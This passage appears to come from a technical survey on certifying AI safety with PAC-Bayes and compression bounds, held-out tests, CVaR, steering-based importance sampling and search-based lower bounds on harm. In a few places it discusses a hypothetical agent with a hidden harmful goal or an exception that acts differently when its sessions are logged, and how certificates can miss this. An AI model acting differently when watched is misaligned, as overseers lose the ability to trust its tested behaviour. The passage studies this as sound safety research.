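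In the extreme case, the company trains nothing on the sample. There is then only one candidate, with prior weight 1, so the complexity charge is zero and the bound is Hoeffding's inequality for a single model. Ordinary testing of a finished model is therefore a special case of the theory, and it requires no assumptions about simplicity.

It can be hard to verify that a large pretrained model is independent of the sample. The safety classifier certificates use public benchmarks, and the researchers say only that they are not aware that these were in the base models' training data. If any of the examples were in that data, the base model would depend on the sample and the proof would no longer apply. A reviewer could ask for examples collected after the base model was finished.

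### Letting the prior learn from data

An analyst can also build the prior from part of the labelled data, as long as the bound uses only the rest. Usually, the analyst trains a model on the first part and gives short descriptions to models close to it. The analyst then trains further on the second part and uses that part to compute both the empirical risk and the charge.

Lotfi and colleagues (2022) tried three kinds of prior on the CIFAR10 photographs. A prior centred on random weights gave an upper bound of 58.2% on the error rate. Centring the prior on a network pretrained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, lowered the bound to 35.1%, and building it from part of CIFAR10 itself lowered the bound to 16.6%.

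They nevertheless argue that the weakest of these three figures is the most informative for understanding why networks generalize. A PAC-Bayes bound constrains only the step from prior to posterior. If the prior comes from the data, nearly all the learning can happen before that step, as it did in their experiments. The complexity charge fell almost to zero because the final model was practically the same as the one at the centre of the prior. The bound was then little more than Hoeffding's inequality applied to held-out examples.

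To check this, they applied Hoeffding's inequality directly to a network trained on part of the data, with no further training and no complexity term. The resulting limits were competitive with earlier data-dependent PAC-Bayes bounds and sometimes better. So the low limit came from observing that the network does well on examples it hasn't seen, and it would be the same even if the network were impossible to compress.

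A data-dependent prior does not always give a tighter limit. Madras and colleagues also tried a context they had optimized to make successful prompts from an earlier run more probable. Their best limit with it, adjusted for sample size, was 0.587, compared with 0.468 for the sentence they wrote by hand.

The objection from Lotfi and colleagues is about explanation, and the bounds remain valid. A company that only wants a low, true limit for a finished model has good reason to use a data-dependent prior or a plain held-out test. The main drawback of a held-out test is that its examples can't be used for training, which matters when labelled safety data are scarce. But a safety argument that relies on simplicity itself needs a prior that doesn't depend on any data, because only then does the complexity charge cover everything the model has learned. On CIFAR10, the error limit with such a prior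 was 58.2%, although the network that Zhang and colleagues trained on the correct labels got only about 14% of new images wrong.

The 80-bit classifier falls between these cases. Its prior does not use the labelled sample, but it includes everything the base model had already learned, and the complexity charge excludes that earlier learning. By Lotfi and colleagues' reasoning, the certificate accounts for the last 80 bits of learning. A harmful goal acquired in earlier training would be part of the base model and would add nothing to the charge.

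## Computing bounds for deep networks and language models

The tightness of a compression bound depends mostly on how many bits it takes to describe the model per training example. If a model makes no mistakes on the sample and needs *b* bits per example, the binary-KL form limits its error rate to about 1 − 2^−*b*, ignoring the small term for δ. One bit per example gives a limit of 50%, a tenth of a bit gives 6.7%, and a hundredth of a bit gives 0.7%. The image classifier that Zhang and colleagues trained on CIFAR10 stores more than 1,000 bits of weights per training image. Since 2017, researchers have lowered this ratio by shortening the description and by finding more examples to count.

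### Image classifiers

Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy computed the first non-vacuous bound for a deep network in 2017. Their network had to separate the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9 in the MNIST dataset. After ordinary training, they searched for a bell-shaped posterior distribution of weights around the trained network, making it as wide as they could without raising the error much. A wide posterior has a small KL divergence because it doesn't specify the weights precisely. Their limit on the error rate was 16.1%, and the measured error was about 3%. The guarantee applies to a classifier that draws new weights from the posterior for every prediction, so it doesn't cover the original trained network.

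Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, sought bounds for networks produced by a standard engineering pipeline, with no retraining to improve the bound. For the full ten-digit MNIST task, they used LeNet-5, which has 431,000 weights. They set all but 1.5% of the weights to zero and rounded the rest to a few shared values, which reduced the network's description to 8.1 KiB. Adding a little random noise to the remaining weights barely changed the accuracy, so they could use a wide posterior, as Dziugaite and Roy had done. This cut the effective description length to 6.23 KiB, or 0.85 bits for each of the 60,000 training images, and the limit on the error rate was 46%.

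They then tried ImageNet, with about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They pruned and rounded MobileNet, a small network, from 5.93 MiB to an effective size of 350 KiB, or 2.4 bits per image. The bound on its error rate was 96.5%. This is non-vacuous, because random guessing is wrong 99.9% of the time. However, the pruned network got only about 40% of the validation images wrong. Zhou and colleagues described their bounds as far from tight and estimated that a sharp one would need a network of about 30 KiB.

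In 2022, Lotfi and colleagues compressed networks during training instead of afterwards. Their method starts from random weights θ₀ and a fixed random matrix *P*, and training adjusts only a short list of numbers *w*:

θ = θ₀ + *Pw*.

A random seed regenerates θ₀ and *P*, so the description needs to contain little besides *w*. They rounded the entries of *w* to a few levels, learning the levels along with the entries, and used arithmetic coding, which spends fewer bits on common levels than on rare ones. A longer *w* lets the network fit the data better but increases the penalty for description length, so they searched for the length of *w* that gave the lowest limit.

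The table gives both methods' limits on the error rate, in percent. All of these limits use priors that do not depend on the data.

| Data set | Random guessing | 2018 limit | 2022 limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90 | 46 | 11.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST (items of clothing) | 90 | 91.6 | 32.8 |
| CIFAR10 | 90 | 100 | 58.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 99 | 100 | 94.6 |
| ImageNet | 99.9 | 96.5 | 93.5 |

Over four years, the limits fell a lot on the easier tasks and by three points on ImageNet. The 2022 limits apply to the network that Lotfi and colleagues actually trained, but they trained it in an unusual way so that it would have a short description.

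### Pretraining GPT-2 in a few bits

Language models have far more parameters than these classifiers, and their usual loss is harder to bound. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its loss on each token is −log₂ of the probability it assigned to that token. GPT-2 has about 50,000 possible tokens, so uniform guessing gives a loss of 15.62 bits per token. But the loss grows without limit as the probability assigned to the actual token approaches zero, and Hoeffding's inequality requires a loss with a limited range.

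Lotfi and colleagues solved this in their work on GPT-2 with what they call prediction smoothing. They mix the model's probabilities with a small share α of uniform guessing over all *V* tokens:

smoothed probability = (1 − α) × model's probability + α/*V*.

With α = 0.1, no token's probability falls below about one in 500,000, so the loss never exceeds 19 bits. Smoothing adds at most 0.15 bits to the loss on any token. The bound applies to the smoothed model.

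Neighbouring tokens are not independent, so researchers needed larger units as examples. They can use whole documents, or cut the training corpus into fixed-length sequences and draw some at random. The random draws are independent, but they come from a fixed collection, so a sequence-level bound limits the average loss over that collection, not over new text from the web.

Lotfi and colleagues shortened the description by combining the random subspace from 2022 with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way to adjust a model by training few parameters. LoRA writes the change to a large weight matrix as the product of two thin ones. For a matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, thin matrices of rank 4 have 8,000 entries instead of a million. The combined method, SubLoRA, generates those entries from a still shorter list *w*. They used it to pretrain GPT-2 from random weights, so the bound's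 penalty for description length covers everything the model learned.

The sequence-level bound on the model's loss was 12.09 bits per token, compared with 15.62 for random guessing. The bound on how often its most likely next token is wrong was 96.17%, compared with more than 99.99% for guessing. These were among the first non-vacuous bounds for pretrained language models. However, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) later acknowledged in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* that the compressed models wrote ungrammatical text. The bounds therefore applied to models of little practical use.

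### Counting tokens instead of documents

The token-level work instead increased the number of examples. A corpus contains far more tokens than documents, and a bound can count every token as an example if it doesn't assume that tokens are independent. Lotfi and colleagues avoided that assumption by using martingales, a mathematical model of a fair game.

Suppose the text so far is fixed. The model then has an expected loss on the next token, averaged over everything that could come next, and an actual loss on the token that does. The difference between the two averages out to zero given the preceding text, like a player's winnings in one round of a fair game. Azuma's inequality gives sums of such differences the same kind of limit that Hoeffding's gives independent examples. For a text of *m* tokens, the result is:

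average expected loss ≤ average actual loss + Δ√((ln 1/*P*(*h*) + ln 1/δ) / 2*m*),

where Δ is the range of the smoothed loss.

The largest model they certified was LLaMA2-70B, which has 70 billion weights, using the 1.2 trillion tokens of the Amber data set. At two bits per weight, the model's description takes about 140 billion bits, or 0.12 bits per token. With α = 0.1 and LLaMA2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the margin is about 3.7 bits per token, compared with 15 bits for guessing uniformly at random. If the examples were documents of 1,000 tokens each, the same formula would give a margin of about 115 bits.

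This much data made extreme compression unnecessary. Lotfi and colleagues used public versions of the LLaMA models, which other researchers had trained normally and then rounded to two, three or four bits per weight. These models write good text, and people use them. The complexity term in the bound also covers the entire model rather than only a small adaptor.

The bound's weakness is that the expected loss on its left-hand side is an average over the contexts in the training text, with only the next token drawn afresh. For the file-server agent, such a bound would cover what it might have written next at each point in the logged sessions. A new session would consist of new contexts, so the guarantee wouldn't cover it even if it were being logged.

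A model can also do well on some of these contexts by memorizing. A fresh draw of the next token will nearly always match the training text after "The capital of France is", but usually won't after "She opened the door and", where a model has to know something about English to predict the new token. Lotfi and colleagues used LLaMA2-7B to estimate how many continuations are plausible for the contexts in Amber, and found that on average there are many. A low limit therefore does require some generalization.

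They also checked whether the quantity on the left-hand side tracks performance on other tasks. They approximated it for GPT-2 models of different sizes and found a 97.9% correlation with average accuracy on those tasks. That's weak support, because the models come from one family, and almost anything that improves with size would show a similar correlation.

### Reinforcement learning with a small adaptor

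The recent bounds apply to fine-tuning rather than pretraining. Researchers freeze a capable base model and count only the length of a small adaptor's description toward the bound. Zhu and colleagues did this in July 2026 for Qwen3.5-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, after reinforcement learning on four kinds of task whose answers a program can check.

The model samples its answers with probabilities that depend on its weights, but the union bound requires randomness from a source that is the same for every model. Zhu and colleagues separate the randomness from the weights with the Gumbel-max trick. Before the model chooses a token, they draw a random number for each possible token from a fixed distribution, the Gumbel distribution. They add these numbers to the model's scores and choose the token with the highest total. This gives the same probabilities as ordinary sampling, but the answer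 is now a fixed function of the prompt, the model and noise that is independent of the model.

Allowing for an unlucky draw of the noise widens the main margin by a factor of 1 + 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of answers per prompt. They used 64 answers, so the factor was 1.125.

Training a tiny adaptor directly by reinforcement learning gave poor results, so they used three steps:

1. They trained a "teacher" with a much larger adaptor by reinforcement learning.
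2. They trained a "student" with an adaptor of only 3,984 numbers to imitate it. The student wrote its own answers, and the teacher's probabilities provided feedback on every token.
3. They rounded the student's numbers to five levels and compressed the result.

The bound holds however the model is trained, so using a teacher does not increase the complexity penalty. On average, the student's description was 14,796 times shorter than the teacher's, and the student kept 84% to 97% of the teacher's accuracy. Without the imitation step, certified accuracy was 15% lower on average.

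The theorem gives the following margins for the four tasks, with δ = 0.05 and the 4,096 randomly chosen prompts that Zhu and colleagues used to estimate accuracy.

| Task | Prompts | Description (bits) | Margin (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 11 |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 8 |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 8 |
| Writing database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 6 |

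Zhu and colleagues report that the certified accuracy is within 6 to 11 points of the student's measured accuracy. It is also 9 to 51 points above the base model's accuracy, so what the student learned carries over to new prompts from the same source. For database queries, they also bounded the average of the reward used in training, which runs from −1 to 1. The guaranteed average was 0.56, compared with measured averages of 0.64 for the student and 0.04 for the base model.

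The certificate covers only the student, which is less accurate than the teacher. Ordinary testing would also give a tighter margin with less work. The two training phases each ran for 200 steps with 64 prompts per step, so together they used at most 25,600 of the 456,285 mathematics prompts. Testing the student on 4,096 of the unused prompts would give a margin of about 2 points without any compression.

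### Safety judges

*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, from November 2026, is the closest of these works to a safety application. The judges are existing safety classifiers that the researchers adapted to four labelled text datasets. The 80-bit adaptor described earlier is the smallest they used for Llama Guard 3 8B. This table gives each judge's test error, followed by the certified limit, both in percent. The number of examples used for each certificate is in brackets, and δ is 0.05.

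| Judge | Egida (792) | OpenAI Moderation (1,344) | Aegis (28,984) | BeaverTails (300,567) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 16.8 / 36.7 | 15.8 / 25.8 | 17.7 / 18.6 | 16.8 / 17.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 20.4 / 39.5 | 20.2 / 30.5 | 28.2 / 32.2 | 21.3 / 22.6 |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 17.3 / 36.1 | 14.9 / 29.8 | 13.9 / 22.7 | 16.5 / 17.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 14.3 / 38.2 | 13.4 / 25.9 | 17.6 / 23.5 | 18.2 / 20.0 |
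| Qwen3Guard 8B | 15.8 / 36.0 | 14.3 / 26.5 | 15.1 / 17.8 | 16.2 / 16.9 |

All twenty bounds are below the 50% error rate of random guessing. On BeaverTails, they are within two percentage points of the measured error, so tightening them further would be of little use. The researchers certify the compressed judge and intend it to be used without further changes, so here the bounds apply to the model that would be deployed.

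A certificate also depends on which models wrote the text. The responses in Egida came from a mixture of ten language models, and a certificate for the mixture does not apply to any one of them individually. The BeaverTails responses came from a single model, Alpaca-7B.

A judge's error rate includes the harmful outputs it misses, so certificates like these also bound the rate of unflagged harmful outputs. But the best certificate in the table would add 16.9 percentage points to the limit on the harm rate, too much for a company that needs to show a harm rate below one in a thousand. Most of that is the judge's actual error, so a tighter bound would barely help.

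The certificates are also uninformative for the most accurate judges. The researchers trained ordinary LoRA adaptors, which made fewer errors on every benchmark, with error rates of 14.0% to 14.6% on BeaverTails. But their descriptions took 0.8 million to 28 million bits, so every limit was 100%.

A plain test on held-out data gives a lower limit on the error rate here as well. The researchers set aside 196 Egida examples for testing, and the ordinary LoRA adaptor for Qwen3Guard 8B got 9.7% of them wrong. Hoeffding's inequality then limits that adaptor's error rate to about 21%, even after correcting for the fact that the researchers used the same test data to pick the best of six versions, while the certified limit for the small adaptor is 36%. On BeaverTails, the plain test gives a limit of about 15% for the ordinary adaptor, and the certificate gives 16.9% for the small one.

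The paper defends its approach by arguing that labelled safety data are scarce, so holding any back for testing is a serious loss, and that a test score doesn't explain why a judge generalizes. The second point is fair. Scarcity should matter most on Egida, the smallest data set, but there a test on fewer than 200 examples gave a much lower limit for a more accurate judge.

### An objection from uniform convergence

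Bounds for ordinary, uncompressed networks have mostly been vacuous. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (2019), Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter argued that the reason may be more fundamental than poor compression. A uniform convergence guarantee bounds the gap between empirical risk and true risk, for nearly every sample, for all the models under consideration at once. Nagarajan and Kolter found cases in which the models generalize well but this guarantee is nearly vacuous, even in its most favourable version, which considers only the models that training would produce.

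One case is a simple linear classifier. Every input contains a weak signal that reveals the correct label, along with thousands of coordinates of random noise. During training, the classifier learns the signal but also memorizes the noise in each training example. To use made-up numbers, on a training example the signal adds 1 to the score for the correct label, and the memorized noise adds 10. On a new example, the noise doesn't match what the classifier memorized and adds almost nothing, so the signal determines the label and the classifier is right.

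Reversing the sign of the noise in every training example produces a sample exactly as probable as the original, because the noise is symmetric. On the reversed sample, the memorized noise counts against the correct label, so the score is 1 − 10 = −9 and the classifier gets every example wrong. Its empirical risk on this typical sample is 1, while its true risk is close to 0. Any guarantee that covers the classifier on both samples must allow a gap of almost 1 between empirical and true risk.

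This also applies to compression bounds. Hoeffding's inequality works in both directions, so the square-root form also limits how far the empirical risk can exceed the true risk (with twice the failure probability). The bound's margin for this classifier must therefore be close to 1 or larger for most samples. So no code fixed in advance can give the classifier a short description, because the memorized noise takes too many bits.

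The usual reply is to certify a different model. In the example, an analyst could delete the memorized noise and keep the signal. The resulting classifier has a short description and is right on the original sample, the reversed one and new inputs. Most of the bounds in this section work this way. Zhou and colleagues certified a pruned network, and Zhu and colleagues certified a student model. Such a certificate covers only the compressed model, so it doesn't apply if the company deploys the original.

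A surrogate certificate closes that gap by using the compressed model as a stepping stone. Jeffrey Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy developed this approach in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (2020), partly in response to Nagarajan and Kolter. In its simplest form, it says that whenever the original model *h* makes an error, either the surrogate *s* makes an error too or the two models disagree. So

*R*(*h*) ≤ *R*(*s*) + the rate at which *h* and *s* disagree.

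A compression bound limits *R*(*s*). The analyst can measure the disagreement between the two models on new, unlabeled inputs, and this estimate needs no complexity penalty because both models are already fixed. Suppose an ordinary LoRA judge disagrees with the judge whose error bound is 16.9% on 5% of 100,000 new conversations. Hoeffding's inequality limits the disagreement rate to 5.4%, so the ordinary judge's error rate is at most 22.3%, with a total failure probability of at most 10%.

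The method works for the original model however complicated it is, which answers the objection. But the original's limit can never be lower than the surrogate's, even when the original is more accurate, as it is here. The method is mainly useful when new inputs are plentiful but labels are scarce, because with a few thousand new labels the company could test the original directly.

### What the bounds have taught about generalization

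If plain testing gives lower limits, the main reason to use compression bounds is that they explain something parameter counts could not. When Lotfi and colleagues shuffled the pixels of the CIFAR10 images, which destroys their visual structure, the networks became harder to compress and the bounds got worse. On rotated digits, building in the fact that a rotated image shows the same object improved the bounds.

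Zhou and colleagues proved that a model that overfits can't be very compressible. If a model does much better on its training examples than on new ones, you can partly tell from its errors which examples it trained on, so it must store information about them, which takes up bits. They also trained 56-layer networks on CIFAR10 with varying shares of random labels. They could remove half of the weights with almost no loss of training accuracy, even when all the labels were random. When they removed more, accuracy fell faster for the networks trained on more random labels.

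Larger language models turned out to be easier to compress, in one sense. With SubLoRA, Lotfi and colleagues got better bounds as they increased the size of the model, up to more than 800 million parameters. They take this as evidence against the claim that larger models are merely better at repeating their training data. However, SubLoRA counts only the short list *w* towards the compressed size. The rest of the network is generated from a seed and adds nothing to that size, however large the network is. The result therefore shows that a list of a given length can achieve more in a larger network.

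In Lotfi and colleagues' token-level experiments, however, the complexity term covered every weight, and the bounds generally favoured models with a smaller compressed size, although some larger models did better than smaller ones with a different architecture. Versions fine-tuned for chat had looser bounds than the originals because fine-tuning had made them worse at predicting ordinary text. People generally prefer the chat versions as assistants, so a tighter bound on this loss doesn't identify the more useful model, let alone the safer one.

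For safety judges, the length of the adaptor predicted the tightness of the certificate much better than the size of the base model did. In 39 of 40 comparisons, the types of adaptor ranked in the same order by length as by certificate. This is partly a result of the formula, which penalizes the length of the adaptor but not the size of the base model.

The finding most relevant to harmful goals is that as Lotfi and colleagues compressed language models further, the models lost their ability to recall memorized facts from the training data faster than their ability to recognize structured patterns. A compressed model can therefore have nearly the same average loss as the original while lacking some of its more specific behaviour. The exception in *ask-when-logged* is specific in this way, and rounding an agent's weights might erase it. The company would then have a valid certificate for a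 rounded agent that always asks, but would still be running the original.

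## From average error to rare harm

To certify that harm is rare, a model must make far fewer errors than the safety judges did, whose best certificate was 16.9%. Suppose the file-server company trains its agent through an 80-bit adaptor, like the smallest one for Llama Guard 3 8B, and the agent produces no harmful output on any of the *n* examples. This is the best possible result, so it shows how low a certified harm rate can go.

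### The price of one in a million

With no failures, the binary-KL form gives this limit on the harm rate *p*:

*p* ≤ (KL + ln((2 + √(2*n*)) / δ)) / *n*.

The 80-bit adaptor has a complexity term of 91 bits, or 63.1 nats. With 100,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the logarithmic term adds 9.1 nats, so the limit is 72.2/100,000, or about 0.00072. The square-root form gives 0.019 from the same numbers, about 26 times as large.

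A held-out test gives a tighter upper limit on the harm rate than either a PAC-Bayes or a compression bound. A finished model with harm rate *p* passes all *n* independent tests with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this probability equal to δ gives an upper limit on *p* of about ln(1/δ)/*n*, or 3/*n* at 95% confidence (δ = 0.05). For 100,000 fresh examples without a failure, the limit is 0.00003.

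Lowering the limit tenfold takes about ten times as many examples in all these formulas except the square-root form. The table gives the number of examples needed if none shows a failure.

| What the company certifies | Charge (bits) | *p* = 0.001, δ = 0.05 | *p* = 10⁻⁶, δ = 0.05 | *p* = 10⁻⁶, δ = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A finished model, by held-out test | 0 | 3,000 | 3.0 million | 13.8 million |
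| An 80-bit adaptor | 91 | 72,000 | 75.5 million | 86.4 million |
| A 576-bit adaptor | 592 | 420,000 | 424 million | 434 million |
| A 70-billion-parameter model at 2 bits per weight | 140 billion | 9.7 × 10¹³ | 9.7 × 10¹⁶ | 9.7 × 10¹⁶ |

At a target of one in a million, each bit of description adds about 693,000 examples to the number required. The entire held-out test requires as many examples as 4.3 bits of description would add. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the company would need about 80,000 times as many examples as the 1.2 trillion tokens that Lotfi and colleagues used to certify a model of that size. It would also need to know whether the output was harmful in each example.

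Labelled safety data are far scarcer than this. The largest data set in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* has 300,567 examples. If an 80-bit adaptor made no errors on any of them, the bound on its error rate would be about 0.00024. At one minute per example, a person would need 50,000 hours to label the 3 million examples for the held-out test.

Raising confidence in a certificate takes far fewer extra examples than lowering the harm rate it certifies. The number of examples depends on δ, the chance that the certificate is false, only through a logarithm. Cutting δ 50,000-fold, from 0.05 to one in a million, therefore requires only 14% more examples for the 80-bit adaptor and 4.6 times as many for the held-out test. A company that wants a one-in-a-million limit on harm has little reason to accept a one-in-twenty chance that the certificate is false.

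A better theorem would still require most of these examples. For a single model, the company can apply the union bound to the exact probability of a clean record and drop the 2 + √(2*n*) from the formula, which reduces 75.5 million examples to 66 million. A perfect prior, which assigns the trained model a weight of 1 in advance, would reduce the number to 3 million. But a model with a harm rate of one in a million has a 37% chance of passing a million tests without a failure, so no valid method can rule it out with high confidence from that record alone. At best, an assumption about inductive bias can remove the complexity term, which still leaves about 3/*p* clean examples to observe if the guarantee comes only from counting failures.

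### What the compression bound saves

The compression bound lets the company train on all its examples, but a held-out test with no failures needs very few examples to give the same limit. If the company trains its 80-bit adaptor on all 100,000 examples, the certified limit is 0.00072. If it instead trains on 95,850 and sees no failures on the other 4,150, the held-out test also gives a limit of 0.00072. The compression bound therefore frees only about 4% of the data for training. A longer description makes the bound looser, so an even smaller test can match it. For the 576-bit adaptor, 715 held-out examples with no failures would be enough.

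The held-out test also tolerates an occasional failure reasonably well. One failure raises the number of examples needed for a one-in-a-million limit from 3.0 million to 4.7 million.

The company can spoil a held-out test by using it repeatedly. If it tests 1,000 versions of the agent on the same examples and deploys one that passes, it must divide δ among the 1,000 versions. This raises the number of examples needed from 3.0 million to 9.9 million, still far below 75.5 million. Changing the agent after looking at individual test results is harder to account for, because the next version may be one that no list of candidates made in advance would include, so the safest course is to collect new examples.

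### Bounding the worst cases

Another approach is to bound the conditional value at risk (CVaR) instead of the average loss. CVaR, which is widely used in mathematical finance, is the average loss over the worst fraction α of cases. Suppose 90% of the agent's sessions have a loss of 0, 9% have a loss of 0.01, and the remaining 1% have a loss of 0.5. The average loss is 0.0059. The worst 5% of sessions consist of the 1% with a loss of 0.5 and another 4% with a loss of 0.01, so the CVaR for α = 0.05 is 0.108. If the agent instead had a loss of 0.0059 in every session, the average would be the same, but the CVaR would be only 0.0059.

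Mhammedi, Guedj and Williamson (2020), in *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk*, proved a bound for losses between 0 and 1. For a single model *h*, it holds with probability at least 1 − 2δ and takes the form

CVaR(*h*) ≤ *Ĉ* + √(27*ĈK* / (5α*n*)) + 2ε*Ĉ* + 27*K* / (5α*n*).

*Ĉ* is the CVaR of the sample. *K* is the KL divergence plus ln(*N*/δ), where *N* is log₂(*n*/α) rounded up. The small correction ε also shrinks as α*n* grows. Mhammedi and colleagues prove the bound by constructing a second random quantity whose ordinary average equals the CVaR of the loss, then applying the standard tools for averages.

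The sample size *n* always appears multiplied by α, apart from its slight effect on *N*. If the company wants to control the worst 1% of sessions, 100,000 sessions do about as much as 1,000 would for an ordinary average. Needing this much more data is reasonable when harm varies in severity. If an agent usually wastes a minute but sometimes destroys a week's work, the tail is worth measuring because the average hides the rare large losses.

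For a yes-or-no harm loss, CVaR contains no new information. Suppose the harm rate *p* is lower than α. The worst fraction α of cases then includes every harmful case, with harmless ones making up the rest, so the average loss over that fraction is *p*/α. If *p* is at least α, all the cases in the worst fraction are harmful and the average is 1. Therefore

CVaR = min(1, *p*/α).

A company that wants the CVaR of the worst 1% to be below 0.0001 needs a harm rate below one in a million, which takes as many examples as before.

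The theorem confirms this. With no failures, *Ĉ* is zero and only the last term remains. If *p* is below α, the inequality becomes *p*/α ≤ 27*K*/(5α*n*). The α cancels, leaving *p* ≤ 5.4*K*/*n*. For the 80-bit adaptor with 100,000 examples, α = 0.01 and a total failure probability of 0.05, this gives a harm rate of at most 0.0038. The ordinary bound gave 0.00072, so the company would do better to divide that by α.

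*PAC-Bayesian Bounds on Constrained f-Entropic Risk Measures* (Atbir, Cherfaoui and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to groups of examples. An equivalent definition of CVaR is the highest average loss under any reweighting of the cases that makes no case more than 1/α times as probable as before. The paper applies this reweighting to whole groups and also limits how far the weights as a whole can depart from a chosen starting point. Some of its bounds apply to a single model drawn from the posterior.

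Suppose the legal department accounts for 2% of the agent's sessions, and the agent does harm in 5% of those and nowhere else. The overall harm rate is 0.001. If the 1/α limit is the only constraint, then with α = 0.1 the analyst can raise the department's weight from 2% to 20%, which gives a risk of 0.01. With α = 0.02, the analyst can give the department all the weight, and the risk is 0.05, which is 50 times the overall rate.

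Atbir and colleagues assume that every group appears in the sample, but even then a small group supplies little evidence. If none of the 100,000 sessions shows harm and 2,000 of them come from the legal department, a plain test gives an upper limit of 0.0015 on the department's harm rate, compared with 0.00003 for the whole company.

### Making rare outputs common

Even after changing the measure, the company still has to wait for harm to appear. Importance sampling shortens the wait by drawing outputs from a different model that does harm more often, then correcting for the difference between the two models.

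Suppose the original model gives a particular harmful answer once in a million attempts, and an altered version gives it once in ten. Each time the altered version gives the answer, we count it with a weight of 0.00001, the ratio of the two probabilities. In 1,000 attempts, the answer should appear about 100 times. The weights then add up to about 0.001, and dividing by 1,000 gives an estimate of about one in a million, which matches the original model's rate.

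Angell and colleagues make the altered version by steering. They average the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) separately over safe and unsafe examples, then take the difference. Adding this difference to the activations while the model writes makes harmful answers more likely. To keep the steered model close to the original, they can mix the two models' probabilities for each token, or let the steered model write the beginning of an answer and the original write the rest. They choose how strongly to steer, how much to mix and when to switch with an automatic search on 10% of the requests.

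Importance sampling matched the estimates from ordinary sampling of 10,000 answers per request, using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It could estimate harm probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. At that rate, there is a 95% chance that 500 ordinary samples would contain no harmful answers. The method also worked on two less dramatic faults, sycophancy and hallucination, with 20 leading but harmless questions for each. Its advantage was larger for sycophancy, which was rarer.

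These estimates are correct on average whenever the altered model can produce everything the original can, but they are not upper limits, and a single run can be badly wrong. Suppose the original model also does harm in a second way, with probability one in 100,000, and steering does not make this harm more common. A run of 1,000 samples has about a 99% chance of containing no example of it. The estimate would then include only the one-in-a-million harm and be 11 times too low. In the remaining 1% of runs, the estimate would be about 0.001, which is much too high. A company that does only one run will therefore probably be falsely reassured.

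Steering cannot cover every possible kind of harm either. The probabilities of all outputs add up to 1, so making some outputs more likely makes others less likely. If the company knows nothing in advance about which outputs are harmful, the harmful ones might be among those that steering makes less likely. A guaranteed upper limit would have to allow for that, so it would require as many samples as it would without steering. Steering reduces the number of samples only if we assume that the steered model does harm in the same ways as the original. That assumption is weakest for a model with a hidden harmful goal that it acts on only under conditions nobody has thought of.

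Angell and colleagues compared their estimates with ordinary sampling, but they left out requests for which 10,000 samples contained no harmful answer, since there was nothing to compare. Their estimates of one in a billion or less therefore have no direct check. They did sample from the reworded requests with the highest estimated risk, and harmful answers appeared about as often as predicted.

They also tried to predict the risk from new requests. Let *F*(τ) be the share of requests whose harm probability is at most τ. The chance that at least one of *n* new requests exceeds τ is

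1 − *F*(τ)^*n*.

For example, if 99.9% of requests are below the threshold, there is a 63% chance that at least one of the next 1,000 will exceed it. Angell and colleagues estimated *F* from 30% of a collection of 7,725 reworded requests, and the formula predicted the results on the other 70% well. This was a fairly easy test, because the collection contains 25 versions of each of 309 questions. A random split puts versions of nearly every question in both parts, so the formula was mostly tested on new wordings of questions already used to estimate *F*.

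### Lower limits that hold with certainty

Sampling can easily miss rare harm, but a search can sometimes prove that it exists. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) does this for a fixed prompt, using the probabilities that a language model assigns to every token it might write.

All the possible answers form a tree. Each branch is a choice of token, and the probability of reaching any point is the product of the probabilities of the choices leading to it. If a search finds two different harmful answers with probabilities of 3 in 10 million and 1 in 10 million, the chance of harm is at least 4 in 10 million. It may be higher, because the search covers only part of the tree. This lower bound has no delta, because the calculation doesn't depend on a random sample.

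Nazeri and colleagues can't search every branch, so they choose which ones to explore using a harmful direction in the model's activations, much like the one used for steering. A poor direction makes the search less productive but doesn't invalidate the result. They also assume that once part of an answer is harmful, nothing the model adds can make it harmless. This lets them stop exploring a branch as soon as the detector flags a partial answer and count the probability of all its continuations as harmful.

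The search and ordinary sampling each had a budget of 1,000 tokens. Ordinary sampling produced only about 10 to 100 complete answers within that budget, none of them harmful. For one prompt to Llama 3.2 3B, it put the chance of harm between 0 and 0.052 with 95% confidence, while the search gave a proven lower bound of 4.1 × 10⁻⁷. At that rate, ordinary sampling would need about 2.5 million answers on average to find one harmful one. In another experiment, the search found an odd, improbable token that was still among the model's ten most likely choices. After writing it, the model gave a harmful answer.

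The lower limits varied with the sampling temperature, which controls how often a model chooses less likely tokens. For the same Llama prompt, the lower limit was 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ at a temperature of 0.2 and 4.1 × 10⁻⁷ at 1.0. The true harm rate may not vary by the same amount, because the search could have missed more at one setting than the other. A certificate should still state the temperature.

The limits are sound only relative to the detector. In three of the experiments, the detector was a short list of forbidden terms. An answer can contain such a term without giving dangerous help, so the search proved a lower limit only on how often the terms appear. Those limits would apply to real harm only if the detector had no false alarms.

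A lower limit can disprove a safety claim. If the company said the chance of harm on that Llama prompt was below one in ten million, the lower limit from the search would prove the company wrong. A lower limit of zero wouldn't support the claim, since a search can fail to find harm that exists. In principle, we could also get an upper limit from the same tree by adding up the probabilities of complete harmless answers and subtracting the total from 1. For an upper limit below one in a million, the search would have to find harmless answers whose probabilities add up to more than 99.9999%, and the limit would still apply to only one prompt.

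### Estimating harm from the model's internals

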